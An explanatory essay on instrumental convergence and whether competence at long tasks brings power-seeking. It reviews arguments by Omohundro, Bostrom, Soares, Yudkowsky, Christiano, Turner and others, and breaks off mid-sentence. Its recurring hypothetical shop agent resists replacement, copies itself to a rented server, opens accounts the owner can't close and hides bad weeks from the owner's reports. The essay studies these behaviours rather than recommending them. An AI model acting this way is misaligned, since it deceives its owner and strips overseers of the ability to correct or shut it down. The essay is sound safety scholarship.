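# Does Competence at Long Tasks Bring a Drive for Resources and Power?

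## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different ultimate aims will share certain intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. Some AI safety researchers, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this thesis to AI systems that are competent at long-horizon tasks, which depend on many linked steps and involve surprises along the way. They argue that a system must choose its actions by predicting where they lead if it is to succeed at a long and difficult task, and that resources, survival and the removal of obstacles will be useful to such a system whatever the task. On this view, competence at long-horizon tasks would bring a drive for power without anyone having to build one in.

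### A shop to run for a year

Suppose the owner of a small online shop puts an AI agent in charge of it on January 1, with one instruction, to reach $40,000 in profit by December 31. The agent is a language model with access to ordinary business software. It can write emails, place orders, set prices, buy advertising and spend from an account that holds $5,000. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes the general pattern, in which a person states an objective in plain language, the model draws up a plan, and the software around the model carries out the plan and feeds back the results so that the model can revise it.

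A year is long enough for things to go wrong. Suppose the main supplier goes bankrupt in March, the payment company freezes the shop's account over a disputed charge in June, and the owner considers replacing the agent with a cheaper one in August. An agent that still reaches $40,000 has probably found a second supplier, kept some cash in reserve and persuaded the payment company to unfreeze the account. No owner would mind any of that. But other steps would also raise the odds of hitting the target. The agent could open accounts that the owner can't close, keep a copy of itself running on a rented server, or leave the bad weeks out of the reports that the owner reads before deciding whether to replace it. According to the claim, the same reasoning leads to both the cash reserve and the copy on the server, so an agent capable enough to think of the first could also think of the second.

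Versions of this shop already exist. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests how well language models run a simulated vending business for a year. Each model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its spot and goes out of business if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, deliveries come late, reliable suppliers close down and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, second to GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Early results with real goods were worse. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a modified Claude model that lost money running a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, partly because employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s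 office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

Vending-Bench scores a model on its final bank balance, so more money always means a higher score, whereas the agent in the imagined shop has a fixed target and could in principle stop when it gets there.

### Means, ends and policies

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. For the shop agent, finding a second supplier is instrumental. Calling the $40,000 profit its final goal would be a guess about how the agent works inside. The agent may pursue the profit only because it pursues whatever the owner asks for. In that case the profit is also instrumental, and the agent would drop it as soon as the owner changed their mind.

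Consequentialist cognition means choosing actions because they are predicted to lead to preferred outcomes. The term is unrelated here to the ethical theory of consequentialism. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes what this assumes about an agent. For example, the prediction that the shop agent will keep a cash reserve holds only if the agent can forecast what happens with and without a reserve, the forecasts favor the reserve, the agent ranks outcomes by whether the shop hits its target, and it takes the action with the better forecast. Forecasting requires a world model, an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action.

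One way to do such reasoning is to work backward from the goal. A $40,000 profit requires about 4,000 sales at a $10 margin, which require stock by spring, which requires a supplier who can deliver in March, which requires an email today. A chess program reasons in a similar way, but only about the board. In Arbital's example of human reasoning, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets someone to the supermarket for milk. The shop agent also has to reason across domains, connecting advertising prices, payment rules and the owner's state of mind.

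A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps an agent's situation to its next action. "Reorder when stock falls below two weeks of sales" is a simple policy. The shop agent's policy is how its neural network maps the messages it receives to an action. The term leaves open whether anything inside the network compares possible futures.

The idealized planner is an agent that does compare them, all of them, and takes the plan that scores best on its goal. Tarsney gives the standard mathematical version. The agent faces a decision tree in which some branchings are its own choices, others are chance events, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy says what to do at each choice. Together with the tree it fixes a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. A utility function $u$ gives every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the value of standing at the start of tree $t$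 is the expected utility of the best lottery on offer there:

$$u(t) = \max_{l \in \mathcal{L}(t)} u(l)$$

Some invented numbers illustrate this for the shop. Let utility be 1 if the shop reaches $40,000 and 0 if it doesn't. A cheap supplier has a 70% chance of surviving the year. The shop reaches its target with probability 0.9 if the supplier survives and 0.2 if it fails, so buying from it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. An expensive supplier that never fails leaves thinner margins but gives an expected utility of 0.75, so the planner chooses it. In August, the probability of reaching the target is 0.75 if the agent stays and 0.4 if the owner brings in a cheaper, clumsier replacement. The utility function gives no value to the agent's survival itself, but keeping the agent in its job raises expected utility because it makes the shop more likely to reach its target.

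Tarsney grants that maximizing expected utility is a substantial assumption. But it concerns how the agent reasons and is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so theorists who want to leave an agent's final goals open like to use it.

A learned system is one whose policy came from training. It may not search over plans or have a single goal. Arbital gives the example of a program that learns the video game Pong. The program may have no model of what happens when the paddle moves and may just repeat what won last time. A rat that knows its maze can also be repeating what worked before. Natural selection has no model of anything, yet it produced spiders whose webs catch flies. Arbital calls such cases pseudoconsequentialist. They behave as if they looked ahead, but only while the future resembles the past. For example, the genes behind our desires did not adjust when humans took up birth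 control.

The shop agent could be a case of this. Its developers might have trained it on thousands of simulated shops with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior preceded a successful final result. If shops with a cash reserve did better, the agent would have learned to keep one. In an ordinary year, an observer couldn't tell it from a planner. In an unusual year, such as one in which cash loses a tenth of its value every month, a planner would spend its reserve on goods to sell, but an agent acting from habit might keep the cash.

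### From Omohundro's drives to Bostrom's thesis

The modern form of the idea goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." His examples include self-improvement, protection of the system's own goals, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. In his conference talk on the paper, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put the argument more briefly, saying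 that a machine whose goal is good chess should try to stay on because it plays no chess when it is off.

Omohundro argued in the talk that this holds for any design, even one that looks nothing like an idealized planner, because of self-improvement. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. Competitors can exploit such flaws, so a system able to rewrite itself has reason to find and fix them first. In the limit, he argued, it will behave like the rational agent of economics. Tarsney, who uses the same model of rationality, is skeptical that optimization must produce such an agent.

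The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, first defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so that a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He then asked what anyone could still predict about such a machine. His instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several things that, once an agent has them, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He listed five:

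- Self-preservation. An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals as they are. A shop agent that somebody reprograms to sell at cost will not make $40,000. Bostrom thought this more basic than survival for software, since an exact copy with the same goal can carry on the work.
- Cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and more information. An agent with good expert advice on call may not need it.
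- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into things the agent values. New pricing software is worth having only if the gains cover the cost of buying and learning it.
- Resource acquisition. Space, time, matter and energy can serve almost any goal given the right technology, and for the shop agent money and computing time do the same on a small scale.

Tarsney notes that most or all of these can be grouped as power, defined broadly as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Much of the later literature therefore uses the term "power-seeking".

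Bostrom attached conditions to the thesis that summaries tend to omit. Agents may find gathering resources not worth the effort if they lack easy ways to gather or use them, or if they compete with others of similar strength. His boldest predictions concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return every year because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. It therefore helps to reserve "instrumental drive" for a standing tendency to pursue an instrumental goal, as distinct from the goal merely being useful.

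### Four claims under one name

Bostrom's definition has a "therefore" in the middle of it, and a good deal of the later dispute is about that step. At least four claims travel under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. Usefulness: power would help with most final goals.
2. Recognition: a capable agent will represent that fact.
3. Pursuit: the agent will act on it.
4. Catastrophic pursuit: it will act on it to a degree that disempowers people.

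Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to study the thesis, distinguishes between whether something is useful and whether it is rational to pursue. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and might well fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something useful depends on the costs, the risks and the alternatives. He complains that talk of what an AI system "will be incentivised" to do confuses the two, because a writer shows that more resources would be useful to the system and then concludes that it will pursue them.

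Some people reply to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost, which would close the gap. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. He also warns against defining "power" as the ability to get what one wants at no cost. That would make power useful by definition, but only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are also useful.

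Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad quotes several recent statements of instrumental convergence that amount only to Goal Realization, but the argument that AI threatens human survival requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

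Thorstad notes that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Whether power is useful depends on the goal, and an agent may have many goals and weigh them against each other. The pursuit of money or power also varies in degree. Thorstad hopes to collect his salary every month, which is a pursuit of money, but robbing banks for it is much rarer, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The shop agent's possible actions vary in the same way, from keeping the cash reserve to writing the misleading report to seeking power far beyond any shop's.

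Neither Gallow nor Thorstad includes a separate step in which the agent recognizes its instrumental reasons. Bostrom did say that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize them, but by intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the link is close to true by definition. Competence at long tasks is a different measure, and whether it requires that skill is disputed. A learned system might even gather resources without recognizing any reason to, because training rewarded it for doing so.

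Tarsney names two more premises needed to get from this argument to a forecast of catastrophe. The first is that developers would struggle to be confident, before deployment, that they had trained the tendency out. The second is that a superhuman agent that valued power would endanger humanity.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Theorems about optimal policies test usefulness, because they identify which options serve most goals for an agent that plans perfectly. Decision-theoretic results about a rational agent with unknown desires test pursuit, though again only for idealized planners. Arguments and experiments on whether long tasks require a world model bear on recognition. Resistance from others bears on pursuit because it makes power harder to gain, and so do the limits that a goal or constraint can place on how much power is worth having. Studies of training test whether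 pursuit can arise in a learned system at all, and game-playing agents offer the clearest setting for observing it. Language-model agents can supply evidence on recognition as well as pursuit, since they write out some of their reasoning. People and organizations have long pursued power among rivals, so their record is a guide to how far competent agents usually take it. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle catastrophic pursuit, so the evidence there has to come from smaller cases and from arguments about how they scale.

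## The argument from success on long tasks to removing obstacles

Omohundro and Bostrom asked what an agent with a goal would find useful. A newer argument concerns what an agent must be like to succeed at long tasks. Its fullest statements are a text conversation between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021 and a blog post by Soares (2023), *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares's organization. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic than Yudkowsky or Soares.

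### Five premises

Soares wrote for people who thought that language models' apparent lack of wants should embarrass those who had predicted goal-driven AI. In 2023 the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares argued that these two observations were "more-or-less the same fact", so a model that got good at long tasks would start to show wants as well. Byrnes (2024), reviewing the post, points out that people who worry about AI are glad that models don't doggedly pursue distant goals, while investors who would like an AI that can found and run a company are sorry about it and are paying developers to change it.

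Soares used "want" in a behaviorist sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside the AI. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting comes in degrees. A chess program already has some of it, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

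Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky numbered the steps, but their reasoning comes to five premises:

1. The world keeps upsetting plans. A long task in a large, complicated world will run into surprises that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that succeeds anyway must keep turning back toward the same target after each surprise.
3. The skill of noticing an obstacle, understanding it and getting past it is general. It also works on kinds of obstacle that the system has never met.
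4. A person who tries to stop or change the system is an obstacle between it and its target.
5. The target need not be the one that developers trained for or that users asked for.

If the first four hold, a system that is good at long tasks will by default try to get past anyone who tries to stop it. If the fifth also holds, it may do so for a goal nobody chose. Yudkowsky kept correcting Ngo's summaries on the words "by default". He was describing what developers would get without special effort, and he thought that someone who really understood minds could build almost anything. He also asked readers not to present any of his points as his main one, since he was answering Ngo's particular doubts.

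In the shop example, the supplier's bankruptcy in March and the frozen account in June illustrate the first premise, since the owner could not have written instructions on January 1 that covered everything of that sort. The second premise rules out an agent that responds to the bankruptcy by losing interest in profit and redesigning the website. The agent illustrates the third when it finds a second supplier and gets the account unfrozen, each time working out what is in the way, who can change it and what would persuade them. A shortage of cash is also an obstacle, so the argument extends to gathering resources. In August the owner thinks about bringing in a cheaper agent, which would lower the chance of reaching $40,000. The owner is now an obstacle too, as the supplier and the payment company were. Soares ends his post by telling anyone who tries to shut such a system down that "you're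 just another wrench."

Soares called the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological. One commenter under the post replied that a trivial claim has only trivial consequences, and sketched a calculation that makes the limit visible. Let $p$ be the probability that the system succeeds, and let $W$ be an event that always defeats it. The system can succeed only when $W$ does not happen, so

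$$p \le 1 - P(W), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad P(W) \le 1 - p$$

A shop agent that hits its target in 90% of years must be able to cope with any single event that occurs in more than 10% of them, as supplier failures may. If the owner tries to replace the agent in one year out of a hundred, the agent could let this happen every time and still have its 90% success rate. A good record is therefore evidence that an agent can handle frequent obstacles, but the argument relies on premise 3 to extend this to rare ones, such as an owner with a shutdown command.

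### Why the skill would be general

Early in the 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less "agentic". He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He thought systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals.

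Yudkowsky answered with a comparison. It is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but isn't close to being able to drive blue ones, even if nobody ever trained it on a blue car. Nearly everything that goes into driving the one goes into driving the other. He thought that solving hard problems and taking over the world overlap in a similar way, because both call for a search. The system looks for an action or plan $x$ that makes

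$$S(R(x))$$

high, where $R$ gives the result of $x$ and $S$ gives that result a score. The shop agent runs such a search when it considers several wordings for an email to the payment company, predicts the reply to each and sends the one most likely to free the account. If it considers several wordings for the monthly report and predicts how the owner will react, the search is the same and only $R$ has changed.

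Yudkowsky called this kind of problem-solving deep and contrasted it with shallow patterns, which are memorized responses to familiar cases. A shop agent that sends every angry customer the same apology is using a shallow pattern. As evidence that deep patterns carry over to new problems, he noted that people can design cars although they have no brain region that evolved for it. He also pointed to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which was simpler and handled a wider range of tasks than he had expected.

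Ngo drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3, since it could do a fair amount of reasoning but had very little agency. He also thought the human example was misleading, because human brains evolved in harsh environments where seeking power was useful, and each generation had to relearn what its parents knew. Nobody teaches a neural network science under those conditions. Yudkowsky agreed about humans, but he described GPT-3 as a great mass of shallow patterns and doubted that adding more layers would turn it into a general intelligence. He added that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one comes without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance also makes people assume that separate abilities go together, and Yudkowsky accepted this. For example, someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

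Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky could show the other what the deep patterns are, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had repeatedly failed to explain them. They got further with examples. Yudkowsky conceded that a system might prove a very hard theorem through memory and deep search alone, without becoming agentic. Ngo contrasted mathematics with running a company, which takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. He imagined an AI that does excellent experiments for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to keep going. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would hold, recalling that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (word fragments), had worked on stretches of about 4,000.

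Ngo's reply does not refute premises 1 and 2. He described how a system could be a brilliant scientist and still be unable to run a shop for a year, but Soares's premises concern systems that can run the shop. By Ngo's own account, those systems need the coherence, memory and motivation that his scientist lacks. Premise 3 remains in dispute. Even if it is true, the red and blue cars illustrate only what a system can do, and an agent that could write a misleading report might never write one. Yudkowsky himself said that developers could try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to.

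A commenter on Soares's post raised a different doubt about how far the skill extends. A chess program gets around every difficulty its opponent creates on the board, but it does nothing if the opponent flips the board over. A want in the behaviorist sense can therefore be confined to one domain. This is less reassuring in the case of the shop agent, because the owner is part of the domain it works in. The agent reads the owner's messages, spends the owner's money and writes the reports the owner uses to judge it.

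### A person as one more obstacle

Ngo next tried to separate planning from acting. He described a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal, then writes a plan that would work in that situation, whether or not it is real. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system could exist and would be somewhat less dangerous. But he said that if someone gives it the actual world as its hypothetical situation, it becomes the dangerous planner, even though nothing inside it has changed. He asked Ngo to picture a time machine with no mind that outputs whatever actions will lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine would output that action without any malice.

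In his notes on the conversation, Soares applied this to shutdown. He imagined a plan for founding a startup that succeeds almost every time someone follows it, whatever competitors do. Such a plan must include ways of getting back on course. He compared it to a laser that has to hit a small, distant target through fog and past mirrors, and so needs a way to refocus and redirect its beam. In this comparison, shutting the AI down is like scattering the beam, and changing its aims is like putting a mirror in its path. Developers who want both success and control are therefore asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves. They want the shop agent to find a way around the payment company's freeze but accept the same freeze from the owner. Yudkowsky liked the analogy, and said that people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a system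 that allows its own shutdown, but every proposal had failed. In 2026, the AI researcher Alex Turner disputed that the danger lies in the plans themselves.

Ngo accepted that solving a problem and manipulating the people involved are not different in kind, but he asked whether training could change the proportions. A system might spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design nanomachines, and that the share has to be so small that the system never finishes the thought. The shop agent is far less dangerous, but running a shop for a year takes thousands of messages, and if only 1% of them went to working out how to handle the owner, that would still be dozens.

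Unlike the laser, an agent may have more than one target. Byrnes, who published his own version of the argument in 2026, notes that an AI could want to finish a long task and also want to act with integrity, as people often do. If the second desire is strong enough, the AI will act on it when the two conflict. The shop agent would then hand over the passwords even though it knows the owner's decision will cost the shop its $40,000. Byrnes finds most of Soares's reasoning correct and familiar, but he thinks nothing in it proves disaster. His objection leaves premise 4 true in a narrow sense, since the owner is still in the way of the profit, but it no longer follows that the agent will do anything about it.

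### A target that nobody chose

Premise 5 is a separate claim, and Soares says he gives it even less support than the others. To do well on long tasks, a system must robustly pursue some target, but that target may be only loosely related to the one its developers intended. He expects "a tangled web of correlates", as in human evolution, which selected for offspring and produced people who want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends.

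Suppose again that the shop agent learned its work in simulated shops, where its developers scored it on profit at the end of the year. It might have come to pursue a growing bank balance, few complaints or cheerful replies from the owner, all of which went along with a high score. In an ordinary year these targets lead to much the same behavior. Soares worries about what happens after training, when the agent faces harder problems and has to invent new ways to solve them. Its users might then discover that it is pursuing neither what it was trained on nor what they asked for, and that it is very good at getting past obstacles.

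This matters for premise 4 because whether the owner is an obstacle depends on the agent's target. An agent whose target is to do what the owner currently wants has no reason to resist the owner in August. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo thought such a target was quite natural. He expected that if developers trained an AI on a large amount of data that rewarded obedience, its obedience would become about as strong as the human survival instinct. People do override that instinct, but he thought obedience that strong would be a pretty good starting point. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strong as the human instinct to explicitly maximize genetic fitness, which people don't have. Ngo replied that evolution could hardly have pointed our ancestors at genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model does have a concept of obedience. Yudkowsky held that hard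 optimization still produces correlates of the thing optimized. Ngo himself mentioned one such correlate, which is doing whatever earns a high rating from people.

Neither side had evidence about trained systems on this point. Premise 5 is worded as a possibility, and it holds in that form. Soares believes more strongly that the learned target is very unlikely to match the intended one, but the conversation does not establish that.

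### Asking about X and asking about Y

In a reply to Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that if a system can reliably tell people which action would bring about the most X, it is still unclear whether the system wants X in any sense that should worry them. One can test this by asking it about Y instead. If the system answers equally well, it doesn't want X in particular and is just good at working out which actions lead to which results.

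Suppose the shop's owner asks a language model every morning which action would most increase the chance of a $40,000 profit, and software carries out the answer. The shop will recover from the bankruptcy and the frozen account, so the arrangement as a whole wants the profit in the behaviorist sense. If in August the owner instead asks how best to hand the shop over to a cheaper model, the model gives an equally good answer, so changing the prompt is enough to change what the arrangement wants.

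Christiano concluded that the argument relies on two meanings of "want". Success at long tasks shows that a system wants things in the sense that it adapts to obstacles when somebody asks it for something. Arguments that AI is dangerous require the system to have wants that people cannot control or test for. He called defining wanting in the first way and then inferring that the system will undermine people's tests and safety measures a sleight of hand.

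He also offered a rival account, in which a system that earns high reward across many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. He expected this tendency to grow with general competence and saw no special link to long tasks. He thought evidence was already coming in, since models in 2023 were completing longer and longer tasks without seeming to want much, and that anyone who had predicted otherwise should take notice. He asked Soares to name a task that AI could not do without wanting, and suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts once AI had sped up research and development tenfold. He didn't think foreshadowing in a novel was a good example, because a writer can decide the ending first, note it down and plant the clues.

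Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster who largely agreed with Soares, defended the broad definition. He argued that a want people can see and steer is still a want, and that it would be confusing to define the word to include loss of control. He preferred to establish first that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, then ask separately how visible and controllable future systems' wants will be. He thought a language model with a suitable prompt and software around it already wanted things to some degree.

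Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, took up that second question. He wrote that in the agents of 2023, engineers had used prompts and ordinary software to build the part that keeps returning to a goal. The language model was the part nobody understood well, and it showed no sign of long-term aims of its own. He compared the arrangement to a company in which an employee thinks only about the present job and a manager thinks about the long run. He thought it might last, but not if developers did a great deal of reinforcement learning and most of the agent's ability came from that. Kokotajlo agreed and said that his own research was about what happens afterward.

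This exchange weakens the argument most. Premises 1 and 2 still stand, since Christiano never denied that a prompted system gets around obstacles. But premise 2 is true of the model, software and instructions together, and the conclusion follows only if it is true of the part that people cannot easily change. If the target is written in a prompt, the owner can rewrite it, and premise 4 fails unless the system protects its current prompt. Another commenter tried to defend the argument by pointing out that a person who describes how to destroy the world, without wanting to destroy it, still wants something, such as to answer the question. This is a fair defense of premise 2, but a system that wants to answer questions well has little reason to stop its owner from asking a different one. The commenter did not expect AI to end up with such a harmless goal, a view that depends on premise 5.

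### Asking again at every step

A participant in the thread answered Christiano with an older comment by Soares about why nobody can get a complete plan out of a machine in advance. Soares asked readers to imagine writing down, before a series of biological experiments, what the experimenter would do after every possible result. The list branches at each experiment and soon becomes too large to store. If the shop met one surprise a week and each could turn out in three ways, a full plan for the year would have $3^{52}$ branches, or about $6 \times 10^{24}$. Writing the plan would also take too long, because a surprising result often forces a scientist to rethink the subject, and the planner would have to do that rethinking for every result that might happen. A reasoner compresses the plan because it only has to think through the results that actually occur.

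Soares concluded that a machine that only answers questions can give few useful answers about a truly complicated task. It may report that it found no plan or ran out of memory. It may offer a plan that includes running another reasoner as events unfold, and people must then be able to trust that reasoner. Or it may ask for new observations and give one action at a time. People will often not understand these actions, so calling the machine an oracle does not make it safer in this case.

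Greenblatt accepted that the plan cannot be written in advance, but asked why one couldn't query the reasoner at each point for a good next action. The system might then want only to give a good answer, and not care how the year turns out. He sketched a training method in which a person reviews one hour of the AI's work towards, for example, a six-month goal, and rates how well those actions seem to serve the goal. In the shop, a reviewer who saw the agent open an account that the owner can't close would give that hour a low rating, even if the account later helped the shop reach its target.

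Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2021. He said that a system selected for getting people to approve its plans is still steering toward an outcome, which is their approval. A shop agent trained in Greenblatt's way might learn to make each hour's work look good to the reviewer. But an aim that extends over an hour gives the agent much less reason to resist the owner's decision in August than one that extends to December 31.

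The exchange about fixed plans therefore supports premise 1 and confirms that something must keep reacting to events all year. It does not show that the thing reacting must itself care about what happens in December. Greenblatt thought it unclear how much performance developers would lose by rating actions hour by hour. He noted that the alternative, training an agent mostly on results that arrive long after its actions, is very expensive.

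## Whether the danger lies in the plans or in how a plan is chosen

Christiano and Greenblatt looked for the danger in what an AI system wants. Some researchers think its wants hardly matter, because most plans that would achieve something very hard are dangerous no matter who makes them. In their view, even a machine that wants nothing could produce a lethal plan.

### Drawing a successful plan at random

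Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). His example of a very hard task is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain as software at high speed. He imagines drawing plans at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, such as a programming language, with short plans more likely to come up than long ones. The drawing stops at the first plan that would produce the emulation. Bensinger thinks that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

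Bensinger argues that some plans that would succeed at a very hard task are harmless, but that the vast majority are not, for three reasons. Success usually takes knowledge and technology that could also be used to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it includes steps to gather resources and eliminate threats. And people are both a resource and a threat, since a plan can put their bodies, food and sunlight to other uses, and they might build a rival AI that follows a different plan. He concludes that the danger is "in the task itself".

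To speak of a majority of plans, one needs a way of counting them. If $w(p)$ is the chance of drawing plan $p$, the claim is that this fraction is close to 1:

$$P(\text{lethal} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{\sum_{p \text{ lethal and successful}} w(p)}{\sum_{p \text{ successful}} w(p)}$$

The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many possible plans. A common choice is to halve a plan's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, so a plan 20 bits longer than another has about a millionth of its weight.

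Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), which paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers a reason to think that safe plans take longer to describe. Wentworth imagined a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He expected most of the promising ones to rely on consequentialist cognition and on acquiring resources. Describing what humans value takes far more bits than describing a process that pursues an outcome, so most of these plans would acquire resources in ways that people would hate. Arnold wondered whether a researcher could ask an AI for plans and throw out the unfriendly ones. But the researcher might not recognize them, and would have to read a huge number of plans before reaching a good one. Wentworth said that the number of possible plans is exponentially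 large and most don't work at all, whereas people picture a hundred plans, half of them reasonable.

These arguments don't establish how many of the plans that would succeed are lethal. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* didn't see why lethal plans should dominate if the only condition is success. Bensinger's reasons support the claim that lethal steps are useful, but a short, safe plan that works fairly well could still outweigh many long, lethal ones.

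### Turner's reply

Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, replied to Bensinger in January 2026, objecting that claims about plans cannot replace claims about how an AI chooses one. He did not argue that advanced AI will be safe.

Turner began by separating two theses that had shared one name. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. Bensinger's argument concerns what Turner named success-conditioned convergence, the claim that most plans that achieve a single hard goal involve dangerous behavior.

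Turner argued that the claims that most goals lead to power-seeking and that most successful plans are dangerous both depend on what he called AI psychology. He meant anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, including its goals, habits and method of search. The first claim requires an account of how the AI gets from a goal to an action, and Turner's own earlier theorems make assumptions about that. The second requires an account of how likely the AI is to pick each plan. Weighting plans by length assumes an answer, perhaps a wrong one. An AI that is averse to lying will settle on different plans from one that hates people. Selection was also part of the older idea, since Arbital's entry *Instrumental convergence* calls a policy an instrumental strategy when someone selects it because they expect it to lead to a later state.

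Turner agreed that the world limits what any planner can do. He imagined standing in a hallway with a few minutes to spare. A one-way door at one end leads to apples, and another at the other end leads to bananas. He can't eat both, however his mind works, but the hallway doesn't determine which door he takes.

He wrote the choice as a function $f$ that takes the set of possible plans and returns one of them. People who say that the danger is in the task, he argued, are assuming a function that looks only at success:

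$$f_{\text{success}}(\text{Plans}) = \underset{p \,\in\, \text{Plans}}{\arg\max}\ P(\text{success} \mid p)$$

A second function, $f_{\text{safe}}$, works like $f_{\text{success}}$ but considers only safe plans. The alignment tax is how much the probability of success falls when the AI uses $f_{\text{safe}}$ instead of $f_{\text{success}}$. The size of the tax depends on the world, but the AI accepts that loss only if it chooses plans with $f_{\text{safe}}$.

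### A safe plan at 80% and a harmful one at 90%

Suppose the shop agent has only two plans for the year. Under the safe plan, it keeps a cash reserve, lines up a second supplier and reports honestly, and it has an 80% chance of reaching $40,000. Under the harmful plan, it still keeps the reserve and lines up the second supplier, but it also copies itself to a rented server and hides the bad weeks from the owner, which raises the chance to 90%. An agent that only maximizes its chance of success takes the harmful plan. An agent that rejects harmful plans takes the safe one, and its chance of success is 10 percentage points lower.

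Many agents would fall between these two, such as the bargainer in the table, which accepts harm only if it adds more than 20 points to the chance of success.

| Safe plan succeeds | Harmful plan succeeds | Alignment tax | Success-maximizer | Rejects harmful plans | Bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0 points | safe | safe | safe |
| 89% | 90% | 1 point | harmful | safe | safe |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points | harmful | safe | safe |
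| 30% | 90% | 60 points | harmful | safe | harmful |
| no safe plan | 90% | 90 points | harmful | declines the task | harmful |

For the success-maximizer, a lead of one point has the same effect as a lead of 60. Only the bargainer responds to the size of the tax. In the last row, Turner agrees that the danger is in the task, because anyone who succeeds at it has done harm. His example is torturing everyone forever. But Bensinger doesn't claim that whole-brain emulation is such a task.

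Turner expected some people to answer that companies will deploy whichever system succeeds most often. He pointed out that this is an argument about economic competition. It depends on how companies trade safety against success, so a list of plans cannot establish it.

The same numbers show what success-conditioned convergence adds. Suppose an observer knows only that the shop reached its target and wants to know whether the agent used the harmful plan. By Bayes' rule,

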